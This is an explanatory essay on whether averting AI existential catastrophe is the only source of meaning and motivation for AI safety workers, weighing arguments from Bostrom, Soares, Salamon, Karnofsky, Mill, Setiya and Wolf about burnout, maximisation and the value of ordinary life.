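# Is reducing existential risk the only source of meaning and motivation for people working on AI safety?

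## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

The sole-source claim is that reducing existential risk is the only thing that gives meaning and motivation to AI safety work, or to the lives of the people who do it. Some people in the field believe this after thinking it through. Others would reject it in conversation but still sometimes feel as if it were true, for instance when they feel they need an excuse to take an evening off. On this view, friendship, health and curiosity have instrumental value, because they help a person keep working on the problem, but no final value, meaning they aren't worth having for their own sake.

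An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count if civilisation later recovered. Advanced AI may pose an existential risk because people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or use such systems to do irreversible damage.

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including existential catastrophe. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (80,000 Hours, 2026) uses the term slightly more narrowly, for any work, technical or not, that reduces catastrophic risk from AI. The best-known technical part is alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who founded the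 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago.

Yudkowsky's essays also gave rise to the rationalist community, a network that formed around the website LessWrong and a shared interest in reasoning well and in AI risk. Many alignment researchers gather on the site, and some publish their findings there first.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most for the time or money spent. Its early members concentrated on malaria nets, deworming programmes and kidney donation. The movement now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants, according to Transformer. It lists existential risk from AI among its top concerns, though many effective altruists give to global health and have no particular interest in AI. Its membership overlaps with the rationalist community.

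### Three claims in one

The claim that reducing existential risk is the only source of meaning and motivation for people working on AI safety conflates three claims that need different evidence. The factual claim is that nothing else motivates the people who do this work. The evaluative claim is that nothing else makes the work worth doing. The practical claim is that people work best if they treat reducing existential risk as the only thing that counts.

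Each form of the claim can be true without the other two, as the case of an invented engineer, Mara, shows. She tests new AI models to see whether they could help someone build a weapon. Only the factual form is true of her if fear of catastrophe is her sole motivation, but her tests also prevent ordinary crimes and the fear makes her careless. Only the evaluative form is true if the tests are useful solely against catastrophe, but she works for the puzzles and the company, and does her best work when those are her reasons. Only the practical form is true if she works for the puzzles and the tests also prevent ordinary crimes, but she catches the most faults in the weeks when she tells herself that nothing but the catastrophe matters.

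So a survey of motives could refute the factual form of the claim without refuting the evaluative form. Refuting the evaluative form, in turn, would not show that believing it harms anyone's output. In conversation people easily move between the three forms, often from "this is the most important reason to do the job" to "I ought not to need any other reason", which is a much stronger claim.

The save-the-world framing describes a job or a life as valuable because it may help prevent global catastrophe. It is weaker than the sole-source claim because it leaves out the word "only". Someone can talk that way and also value the job for its colleagues, its intellectual interest or its more immediate benefits.

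### Meaning, motivation, happiness and duty

Meaning in life is what makes a life or an activity seem worthwhile. Motivation is whatever gets a person to act, even something as minor as a deadline. Happiness is how pleasant and satisfying a life is to the person living it. A moral duty is something a person ought to do whether or not it feels worthwhile or pleasant. A parent up at three in the morning with a sick child may have meaning, motivation and duty but little happiness. Someone filling in a tax return has a duty and a motive, but probably little meaning or happiness.

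Meaning and motivation are the two things people in AI safety most often conflate, and Ajeya Cotra, an effective altruist who works on AI risk, describes how they diverged for her. In *Making meaning better*, she recalls finding effective altruism in high school and treating its canon almost as scripture. She took part of its teaching to be that the point was to do the best thing, however one felt about it, and emphatically not to gain a sense of purpose. In practice, though, the thought of saving several babies a year through donations felt "astoundingly meaningful", and she rebuilt her life around it.

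As her impact grew, the feeling shrank. The most important cause to work on turned out to be hard to understand, most routes to impact looked likely to fail, some looked likely to do harm, and the work filled up with email and office politics. Cotra kept working, though she took a few months off in the autumn of 2024, in large part because she had run down what she calls her "meaning tank". This is one person's recollection, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is. But it does show that a person can keep acting for the sake of impact while getting little sense of meaning from it, at least for some years, and that this can eventually cause problems.

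### Where the framing came from

Cotra quotes a passage that has "always stuck with" her. It comes from Yudkowsky's *Something to Protect* (2008), in which he mocks the advice that unhappy people should pick an altruistic cause to suit their personality, as they might pick living-room drapes. The essay is about where skill in reasoning comes from. Yudkowsky begins with a motif from Japanese fiction, in which characters draw their power from someone they want to protect, but in Western superhero comics, heroes get their powers first and then look for something to do with them. He thinks rationalists are like the Japanese characters, in that they first have something to protect and develop their skill because of it.

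Yudkowsky's example is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a gamble that has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 lives on average, yet many people prefer the certainty and feel virtuous about it. He then asks the reader to imagine that their daughter is among the 500. Her chance of survival is 80% under the certain option and 90% under the gamble, and a parent who cares more about her than about looking principled will do the arithmetic. He argues that people give up a cherished idea of what is rational only when something matters more to them than their pride in being rational. He reports that his own reasoning improved past a certain level only once he had "something terribly important" to do.

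That argument comes closest to the practical form of the sole-source claim, but it is much narrower. Yudkowsky is writing about learning to reason well, and he supports his argument with his own history and an analogy from fiction that he declines to treat as evidence. The thing worth protecting doesn't have to be the world; his examples are a daughter and a single "most precious person". He also holds that nobody masters rationality without appreciating its beauty for its own sake, which gives final value to something besides the cause. The essay's only support for the sole-source claim is its model of loyalty, in which a person strictly subordinates other attachments to a higher cause.

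Yudkowsky did not offer the cause as a cure for emptiness either. When a commenter wrote that nothing felt desperately important to him and asked whether he was doomed, Yudkowsky replied that he could not answer from experience, because his own cause "just fell into my lap". He had deliberately left that cause out of the essay, explaining in another comment that naming it would have made the piece "overt propaganda". He returned to the subject a year later in a post called "The Thing That I Protect". According to the summary in MinibearRex (2013), *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, he is driven by the prospect of a future much better than the present, rather than by Friendly AI (his early name for AI that is safe and beneficial) or even the preservation of human values. On that account, preventing catastrophe is valuable as a means to the lives that people would go on to lead.

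Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who later led the institute, added the emotional side of the framing in *On caring* (2014). The essay starts from scope insensitivity, the failure of human feeling to grow in proportion to the number of people or animals affected. Soares writes that his "care-o-meter" can handle about a hundred and fifty people. He argues that feelings are a poor guide to what deserves effort, because saving the world would feel about as good as saving one life.

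Soares illustrates the alternative with Daniel, a student who hears about seabirds caught in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel decides that cleaning one bird is worth three minutes or three dollars. He then multiplies by the thousands of birds affected and finds that he cares about them enough to justify at least two months' hard work or $50,000. The same reasoning applies to factory farming, poverty, war and the future of humanity, so "everything is his problem", and the total soon exceeds all the time and money he has. Daniel ends up giving the birds nothing, because other problems have a stronger claim on whatever he could give.

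The essay conflicts with the evaluative form. Daniel's multiplication makes more things matter, and the birds are still worth saving after he decides not to save them. Soares also lists global poverty beside the long-term future as a cause that deserves more resources than exist. The essay gives little support to the factual form either, since Soares is writing for people whose feelings do not move them enough, and he advises them to act on the numbers anyway. He adds that readers need not share his viewpoint to be good people, that he is not trying to guilt them into giving, and that guilt seems a poor long-term motivator.

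Even so, the story of Daniel contains the reasoning that later causes trouble. If the reason to leave the birds is that the same three minutes are better spent on a bigger problem, a reader may ask what could ever justify spending them on a bath or a novel. Soares does not say that nothing could, but he does not set a limit either. Some readers admired the essay but did not accept its premises. *On 'On Caring'*, a response on LessWrong, calls it a moving appeal to do good and then explains why many of its intuitions do not ring true.

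Effective altruism extended this way of thinking from donations to the choice of a job. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a career, advises people on how to do the most good with theirs. Over the 2010s, much of the movement also shifted its attention towards the long-term future, arguing that far more people could live in the future than are alive now.

80,000 Hours' current advice on fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and supporting people for AI safety, partly reflects the approach. It recommends the work because an hour of it may enable many hours of research by others. It names sincere dedication to AI safety as the most common trait among successful fieldbuilders, arguing that belief in the mission helps them sustain their efforts and inspire others. But it also discusses pay, professional networks, career progression and the gratitude of the people one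 helps, which suggests that it doesn't assume the mission is its readers' only motivation.

Not all effective altruists accept that the far future should take priority. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) described its EA respondents as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism, the view that gives the long-term future great moral weight. This description rests mainly on answers to two statements, one welcoming the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and one saying that such causes should be its primary focus. A commenter pointed out that both statements concern the movement's priorities, and that a person might accept longtermism as a philosophy and still want the movement to spread its efforts.

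None of these writers fully asserts that reducing existential risk is the only source of meaning and motivation for people working on AI safety. A reader can still reach that claim by combining three ideas and applying them to a whole life: strict loyalty to a cause from Yudkowsky, the endless list of better uses for one's time from Soares, and the habit of comparing careers by their impact from effective altruism.

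### Who does the work now

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote these essays, very few people had jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours puts the number working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated about 400, up from an earlier figure of 300.

The 2025 figure is probably too low. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety roles, and one provider's alumni are unlikely to make up almost the entire field. Counts built from lists of AI safety organisations miss people elsewhere, including university researchers who do relevant work but don't call it AI safety. Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, also estimate that fellowships will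 train around 2,000 new AI safety researchers in 2026, and around 300 people for other roles.

Some people working on AI safety study the inner workings of AI models or test them for dangerous abilities. Others draft policy, teach courses, make grants, run events or report on AI for newspapers. Their employers include AI companies, non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, universities, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

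Many people came to AI safety without passing through LessWrong or effective altruism. Until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' wariness to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe gave some practical reasons why people were rushing into one branch of it: students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". The pizza is a joke, but safety, like any fashionable research area, does attract people for practical reasons.

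The older communities still have more influence than their share of the workforce would suggest, because they supply much of the money. Coefficient Giving, which has close ties to effective altruism and is the main funder of Transformer, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A researcher who has never read Soares may therefore work for an organisation whose founders and donors have read him.

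### What burnout means

Burnout could most directly undermine the practical form of the claim, since a way of thinking that wears people out is unlikely to bring out their best work for long. The World Health Organization defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work, so general unhappiness or fear about the world's future does not qualify by itself.

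Researchers measure three dimensions of burnout. Exhaustion is a lack of energy. Cynicism, or detachment, is a growing mental distance from the job or a negative attitude towards it. Reduced professional efficacy is a sense of no longer doing the job well. Questionnaires usually score the three separately, and the scores can differ. One researcher may be exhausted and still believe in the project, while a colleague with plenty of energy has stopped caring about it. A survey that only asks people whether they have burned out cannot distinguish these two cases.

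## Do the stakes mean that everything else must serve the mission?

The usual argument for the sole-source claim has four steps:

1. The future could hold far more worthwhile lives than the present does.
2. So even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than any ordinary good, such as a friendship or a holiday.
3. Few people work on the problem, so an extra hour of work on it makes a difference.
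4. An hour spent on anything else is an hour not spent on the problem, so it needs an excuse.

In a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews guests for the show, described the last step as something people in her position have to grapple with. She said that every moment they spend playing board games or on holiday is time they don't spend trying to reduce existential risk or help suffering animals. She was describing a thought that makes the work hard, not recommending that people live by it.

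### How large could the future be?

The first two steps draw heavily on *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses for every second that it delays settling other star systems. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. On that estimate, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives with each second of delay.

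Bostrom reached his higher figure by counting simulated minds instead of biological people. He used estimates that the energy of a single star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. Each second of delay then means losing about 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard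 utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of well-being. In the paper's abstract, he wrote that they should focus all their efforts on it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, people who use the title phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space rather than from expanding late.

The conclusion depends more on several assumptions about value than on the astronomy. Settling other stars has to be possible, and the lives there have to be worth living. Creating an extra happy person has to count as good, just as helping an existing person does. The value of lives has to keep adding up as their number grows, and it can't shrink much merely because they lie in the distant future. Bostrom argued that these last two conditions can be relaxed somewhat, as long as a significant part of what is good still adds up. A person also has to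 be willing to act on expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability), even when the probability is very small.

Bostrom also considered people who reject the assumption about creating extra lives. On a person-affecting view, people have obligations to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to create additional happy people. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy the resources of other stars, extinction is bad mainly because it takes an average of about 40 years from each living person. Bostrom placed that loss in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. He therefore called existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern" for someone with this view, and said they should look for the cause they are best placed to contribute to.

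He then partly withdrew that concession. If there is even a 1% chance that some living people will survive long enough to share in the benefits, perhaps because researchers find a way to halt ageing, their expected gain could still be astronomical. But on this version of the argument, people have a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful, because those alive today gain only if they survive until the benefits arrive. They would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe, so the argument does not justify putting safety above everything else.

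### An emergency for people alive today

Even many effective altruists seem lukewarm about longtermism, so an argument that relied on 10²³ future people would leave many of them unmoved. The argument from emergency doesn't depend on future people. Its premises are that advanced AI could kill everyone now alive and that such AI is likely to arrive soon. On this argument, someone who would put down a novel to pull a child out of a burning house should also put it down to work on AI safety.

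An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument can feel. Suppose 2,000 people each work on AI safety for 2,000 hours a year over five years, and together they lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average. The group works 20 million hours in total, so each hour saves four lives, and someone who spends a three-hour evening on board games instead of working saves twelve fewer people.

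It would be hard to enjoy the game while believing that, but four lives an hour is an average. What is lost by taking one evening off depends on what that evening's work would have added. Most of the group's success might come from a handful of projects, in which case an extra hour on any of the others might achieve nothing. A shortage of workers makes each hour more valuable only where there is useful work to do and somebody knows how to do it.

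The argument can also rest on self-interest, as Rob Bensinger argued in a comment on Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). He objected to treating AI risk and daily life as separate. He wrote that a parent who wants a child to go to college should save for the fees and also look for ways to lower the chance that AI kills the child first. He did not see this as self-sacrifice, because the alternative was letting AI kill him and everyone he loved.

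Another commenter, posting as "cat from /dev/null", doubted that the two kinds of effort compare so easily. About $200,000 covers the difference between a top American college and a state school for four years, which gives a child a modest but fairly dependable benefit. Nobody can buy a 10% cut in AI risk for that sum. One parent's work on AI safety will usually change their own child's chance of survival only very slightly. The work looks enormously valuable only if we count everybody else's children, so the demand that people give up everything else for it still rests mostly on altruism.

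### Does rest pay for itself?

The most common reply to these arguments is that rest and friendship make people more productive, so time spent on them also serves the mission. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, gave a version of this reply to Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that an athlete who cares only about winning at the Olympics still takes days off, and that a runner who always goes at top speed gets injured.

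Overwork wears some people out, but whether that justifies a shorter week depends on how long the work will matter. In an invented example, Tomas works 60 hours a week and has a 25% chance each year of leaving the field for good, while Ruth works 42 hours and has an 8% chance. On average, Tomas will stay for 4 years (1 ÷ 0.25) and Ruth for 12.5 (1 ÷ 0.08). Multiplying years by weekly hours gives 240 for Tomas and 525 for Ruth, so she contributes more than twice as much over an open-ended career.

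If only the next three years count, the order reverses. Tomas contributes 60 in the first year. He has a 75% chance of still being there in the second, which adds 45, and about a 56% chance in the third, which adds nearly 34. His total is about 139, and the same calculation gives Ruth about 116. She overtakes him in the sixth year.

| Years that count | Tomas (60 hours, 25% leave each year) | Ruth (42 hours, 8% leave each year) |
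|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 |
| 3 | 139 | 116 |
| 5 | 183 | 179 |
| 6 | 197 | 207 |
| No limit | 240 | 525 |

Few people think their work will matter fully until some date and then not at all, but a gradual decline gives a similar result. If an hour of work loses more than about 24% of its value each year, perhaps because many people are joining the field, Tomas contributes more over a whole career too. If people gain skill as they go, later hours are worth more and Ruth's lead grows.

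So the productivity reply justifies rest on long timelines but may count against it on short ones. It may also fail for anyone with unusual stamina. Suppose Tomas could work 60 hours with only Ruth's 8% chance of leaving. His total would rise to 750, and the reply wouldn't justify taking the other 18 hours off. It also wouldn't justify seeing a friend whose company he loves but who keeps him up late and leaves him slow the next morning. Because the reply justifies rest and friendship only when they help the mission, it concedes the sole-source claim.

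Greenberg also thinks the reply encourages people to deceive themselves. In his experience, those who think they must justify everything by its impact feel great pressure to find an impact-based reason for whatever else they want. He prefers to say that he has friends because he values human connection and they bring him joy, "not because it makes me more effective". Rodriguez described the opposite mistake. Some people distrust any talk of sustainable work because they suspect it is an excuse for self-indulgence, but a pleasant habit may well be useful too.

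### When an emergency lasts for years

Salamon, who has been involved in AI safety since about 2008, wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* after various people told her they had put parts of normal life on hold because of AI. She writes that someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip sleep, while someone with a year will probably achieve more by going to bed. She adds that people can also draw on their savings, their friends' goodwill or their physical fitness, and that the consequences of each take a different amount of time to appear.

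So far this resembles the comparison between Tomas and Ruth. Salamon's second consideration, how well people understand the problem, can justify an ordinary life even when time is short. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what to do, and it may make sense for them to take a mind-numbing job with long hours. If nobody knows what would help, it is better for people to protect their general abilities, because the problem may turn out to require one of them.

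She thought AI risk was poorly understood. The most dangerous period might come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, but she based her advice more on the lack of a good "map" than on any date. She suspected that many of the people burning themselves out on one path might do at least as much good by building general capacities, even over five years. Her list includes scientific knowledge, engineering skill, experience of finishing projects in groups, honesty and the ability to form deep friendships.

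Salamon allows that an emergency can change a life for the better. She compares AI risk to a brush with death, which can make people drop habits and obligations they never really wanted. To tell this sort of change from panic, she suggests looking at whether the person is now exercising, studying and keeping a decent home, or is living on stimulants and has no energy to take an interest in anything new.

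Buck, a commenter on Salamon's post, suggested that high levels of burnout might be worth accepting, though he said he was very unsure. He thought some people are good enough for an AI safety job if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. For such a person, the best choice might be to try the longer week and leave the field permanently if it proves unsustainable. This is especially true if labour now is worth much more than labour later, when more people will want to do the work. His point about hiring complicates the example of Tomas and Ruth, which assumes that both of them can get a job.

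Salamon replied that she would agree if success depended on one engineering project and each person's contribution mattered for only a year or two. She didn't think either was true. Newcomers can become more productive within two years, and people who miss out on one job can contribute somewhere else. The work also depends on noticing when a project has stopped making sense, and she expected people averaging 35 hours a week to do this more often than people averaging 60. In 2009 she had told herself she need only work hard for five or perhaps ten years, because after that her part in the effort would be negligible, but in 2022 she still didn't think it was.

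Neither of them had data on how hours affect the quality of this research, so the exchange doesn't settle who was right. Salamon's reply also assumed that transformative AI was more than two years away, and probably more than five. People who now expect it sooner can't rely on that part of her reply, but her point about poor maps still applies if they don't know which work will help.

A commenter called steven0461 replied to her argument by asking how an extra hour on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more about AI risk than an extra hour of thinking about AI risk. The question is fair, because a general case for broad abilities doesn't show that any particular hobby is more useful than any particular hour of work. Ben Pace raised a related doubt. He thought people spend much of daily life watching videos and seeking status, which builds no great capacity of any kind. Someone who accepts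 these objections and still wants to spend an evening repairing a motorcycle needs a reason unrelated to AI.

Salamon is "actively not excited" about people shelving romance or children because they think AI risk demands it, though she calls this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. Part of her evidence is her own history. Around 2016 she badly wanted to try for a child, but decided she probably shouldn't, given short timelines and her ability to contribute. She consulted friends, examined her feelings and seemed fine for some years. Later she found herself in "a sort of bleached out depression", with difficulty caring about anything, and she came to think the decision was partly responsible. This is one case, and she says the connection was hard to perceive, but it suggests how someone might damage their motivation by sacrificing a deep personal goal to the cause, even after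 weighing the choice carefully.

*A simple argument for trying less hard*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that extra effort doesn't necessarily help because AI safety work can backfire. A bad regulation can make matters worse, activists can turn people against their own cause, and safety research can speed up the development of the technology it aims to control. The post argues that people should therefore think carefully about whether they are doing good, and that pushing very hard makes this more difficult because it leaves them less time to reflect and makes them more eager to believe their work is useful. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, a prominent grantmaker in the field, who thinks the odds that his own actions do more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49.

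With odds like that, taking the evening off for board games would sacrifice far fewer lives. If each hour of work had a 51% chance of saving four lives and a 49% chance of losing four, it would save 0.08 lives on average, and the evening off would sacrifice about a quarter of a life instead of twelve lives. That is still a great deal to give up for a board game, so uncertainty of this kind does not defeat the argument from emergency. But a slight error in the odds would turn the benefit into a harm, and an hour spent checking a project's direction may then be worth more than many hours spent advancing it. The weak point is the claim that hard effort distorts judgement, which the post supports mainly by remarking that this is well known in psychology. The post also leaves open whether the reasons for trying harder outweigh this distortion.

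### What if people maximise the wrong thing?

All these replies still treat ordinary life mainly as a means. Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, questions whether people should maximise at all. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, he argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is really sure of having chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they can't define it precisely or measure it reliably, and they disagree profoundly about what it is. Some think a future with more people would be better, others think it would be worse, and each group could in principle devote itself to defeating the other.

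Karnofsky expects the damage to appear first in how people behave. It isn't clear whether someone trying to maximise total well-being should keep an inconvenient promise, or stay honest when a lie would raise more money for a good charity. If 80% of the utilitarians in a community decided in favour of honesty and 20% against, he thinks the minority would make the whole community noticeably untrustworthy. He also expects an all-out maximiser to be a bad friend, a bad partner and a narrow thinker, with no interest in subjects that aren't clearly relevant to the goal.

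One response is that these would be errors in maximising, because a competent maximiser will keep promises and see friends if doing otherwise leads to worse results. NunoSempere, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, made roughly this argument, suggesting that better estimates of expected value could solve some of the problems and that people should switch to them once they are good enough. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, asked how anybody would know when the estimates were good enough.

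Karnofsky thinks honesty is good in itself as well as useful, and says he would have trouble accepting a conclusion against it even if the reasoning looked sound. He also separates a goal from the effects of telling people to pursue it. A perfect maximiser might avoid every trap, but a movement that urged thousands of imperfect people to maximise would lead many of them into one. This distinction matters for the practical form of the sole-source claim, because treating existential risk as all that counts might hurt efforts to reduce it.

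When he wrote the post, Karnofsky thought most effective altruists avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values. He described them as taking a job with an unusual mission, giving away an unusual amount of money and otherwise living much as they would have anyway. Critics disputed this description from both sides. Ardenlk, commenting on the post, thought the strongest pressures already pushed people towards moderation, since they want to be liked, to have families and to avoid looking strange, and worried more that the community would forget what was valuable about maximising. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, replied that effective altruism doesn't require maximising, and that in many or most places its community had already gone too far in that direction and suffered substantial damage.

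Both critics could be right about different groups. Michel Justen wrote in the same comments that someone who moves to a place dominated by one belief, such as AI safety in Berkeley, will win approval by maximising along with everyone else. Someone whose family and friends have never heard of the cause faces quite different pressure. None of these writers measured how common either situation is.

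### The most valuable thing and the only valuable thing

Even if all the objections fail, and reducing existential risk is the most valuable thing a capable person can do with an hour, it would not follow that nothing else has value. Someone who can take only one of a £50 note and a £5 note should take the £50 note, but the £5 note still has value.

Bostrom's case for preventing extinction depends on other things having value, since for him, as for Yudkowsky, the point of preventing it is the lives that would follow. He allows that meaningful relationships, noble character, individual expression and the appreciation of beauty may be part of what makes those lives good. If a friendship on a planet in another galaxy will be valuable for its own sake in a million years, then so is a friendship in Berkeley this year. Similarly, a utilitarian who cares only about pleasant experiences has to accept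 that the pleasure of tonight's board game is valuable for its own sake.

A defender of the four-step argument can accept this and say that tonight's friendship has value, but never enough to compete with the mission. This is now a claim about what people ought to do, and it needs the further premise that a person must always choose the most valuable option available. Ordinary morality has no such rule, and a nurse may go home at the end of a shift even though more patients are waiting. A strict utilitarian will reply that ordinary morality is too lenient, and philosophers have long argued about that. But even if the utilitarian is right, a duty to put the mission first, however demanding, does not make everything else meaningless.

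Justen wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that he maximises impact only when he is working, and that he would be lying to himself if he called climbing merely a means to more impact. He can hold this view and still consistently believe that his work matters more than his climbing.

Mara, the invented engineer who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, might have an urgent test to finish on the evening of her father's birthday dinner. If her work is the most valuable thing she can do, she may have to miss the dinner, but she loses something by missing it and owes her father an apology. If the servers then fail and she can't keep working, she has a good reason to go after all. But if her work is the only thing with value, she loses nothing by missing the dinner, and when the servers fail she has to ask whether an evening with her father would make her a better tester on Monday. She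 would also have nothing worthwhile left to do if she and her colleagues succeeded and the danger passed for good.

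## Can a life or a job be meaningful without saving the world?

The nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart Mill was 20 when he asked himself what he would have left if his cause succeeded. Nearly five years earlier, he had read Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and decided to be "a reformer of the world". In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls tying his happiness entirely to this aim. He thought this was safe because there would always be more progress to make.

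In the autumn of 1826, John Stuart Mill was in a low mood and asked himself whether it would bring him great joy if every reform he hoped for could happen at that instant. He wrote that "an irrepressible self-consciousness distinctly answered, 'No!'" He had expected to find all his happiness in pursuing these reforms, and now that they no longer attracted him, he felt he had nothing left to live for. He kept working through the winter out of habit and even gave speeches at his debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing about them.

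Mill blamed his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to make him take pleasure in whatever benefited mankind. They had also trained him to analyse everything, and he came to believe that analysis wears away feelings that rest only on habit. He compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder but no sail. Some months later he wept over the memoirs of Jean-François Marmontel, a French writer who as a boy had resolved to take his dead father's place in the family. After that, Mill began to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, and he again felt moderate excitement about working for the public good. He relapsed several times before William Wordsworth's poems, which he first read in 1828, helped him recover fully.

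This is one man's carefully edited memory of a depression. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the book notoriously guarded and notes that Mill cut emotional wording about his father from an earlier draft. Mill's strange upbringing may also explain the collapse better than his devotion to a single cause. But he expected no joy from the success of his reforms even though he reports no doubt that they were worth making, so believing in a cause is evidently not enough to make a life feel worthwhile.

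One lesson Mill drew was that people become happy by aiming at something other than their own happiness, such as the improvement of mankind or an art they pursue for its own sake. In *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), Kieran Setiya finds this diagnosis bizarre, because Mill had been aiming at the improvement of mankind all along.

### If rescue were all there was

Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, thinks Mill came closer to the truth when he suspected that the flaw in his life was "a flaw in life itself". Mill wondered whether pleasure depended on struggle, so that people would stop enjoying life once reformers had made everyone free and comfortable. Wordsworth's poems reassured him because the pleasure they gave didn't depend on struggle and would grow as conditions improved. On Setiya's reading, Mill's life before the crisis contained no hint of anything worth doing except reducing other people's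 suffering. If a life without suffering is the best anyone can hope for, never being born would be just as good.

Setiya later put the distinction more plainly in *Facing your midcareer crisis*, an essay on careers in the NZ Herald. Work has ameliorative value when it solves a problem or meets a need that people would rather not have. Activities have existential value when they make life worth living. An ambulance crew's work has mostly ameliorative value, while the patient's first evening back home has existential value. If all value were ameliorative, the only reason to save people would be so that they could save others, and nothing would make the lives they saved worth living.

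The English philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point against utilitarians in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Someone whose project is to help everyone else's projects succeed needs other people to want something more particular, such as a family, a garden or a career in music, because otherwise there would be nothing to help with.

The argument from the size of the future already assumes that future lives would contain good things. Setiya's argument also applies to people motivated only by the emergency, because they too must think that the lives they hope to save contain something besides emergencies.

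It doesn't follow that each person must have such things in their own life now. Setiya doubts that Mill would have been making a mistake if he had never broken down and had gone on working to improve the world without feeling any need for poetry. He also allows that "in sufficiently bad conditions" the best life might be one devoted solely to the good of others. People who think advanced AI has created such conditions can therefore accept most of his argument and still give up everything else for a few years, though they can't say that what they gave up was worthless.

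Setiya also came to think that a shortage of existential value didn't fully explain the crisis. A scientist who loves discovery for its own sake may solve one problem after another and still feel that her life is an endless succession of tasks. He traces this to the difference between telic activities, which aim at an end point, such as walking home, and atelic activities, which don't, such as going for a stroll. In his view, someone who cares only about finishing projects keeps removing the things that give their life meaning.

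Preventing an AI catastrophe is telic, meaning that it aims at an endpoint, at least for people who see it as a danger humanity has to get past. Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, which have no endpoint, such as spending time with friends or studying philosophy. He advises scientists to solve problems partly for the sake of working on them. Safety researchers would be taking this advice too far if they were sorry to see the danger go. Setiya himself thinks finishing a project can be valuable for its own sake, and that it would be insane to preserve suffering so that reformers had something to do. Mara can want the risk from AI-assisted weapons to disappear and also enjoy careful measurement and the company of her colleagues. If the risk did disappear, she could find the same pleasures in another job.

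### Loving something worth loving

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) gives a more general account of what makes a life meaningful. She argues that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must care fairly deeply about something worth caring about, and must do something about it, for example by creating, protecting or honouring it. By this standard, someone who is bored by everything they do lacks meaning, and so does someone who happily spends all day every day on crossword puzzles. Approving of a worthy cause without doing anything for it isn't enough either.

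Wolf builds this account on what she calls reasons of love. She describes staying up all night to get the wings on her daughter's butterfly costume to stand out at a good angle. She does it because she loves her daughter, not for her own good (she badly wants to sleep) or because she thinks it is her duty or the best thing she could do for the world. Similarly, she struggles over a philosophy article because she wants the argument to be sound. In her view, such reasons can fully justify what a person does even if another choice would have been better for that person or for the world.

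Work on AI safety can easily meet Wolf's conditions, and so can teaching the cello. A job in AI safety can meet them through a well-taught course or a beautiful experiment as well as through its effect on the risk of extinction. Wolf thinks the popular advice to join something "larger than oneself" is misleading if people take it to refer to size. In her view, the thing must have value independent of the person who cares about it, and her examples of meaningful lives include the painter Cézanne as well as Gandhi. Even a researcher who believes her project may save billions of people has only part of what Wolf requires if she feels alienated from all of her daily work.

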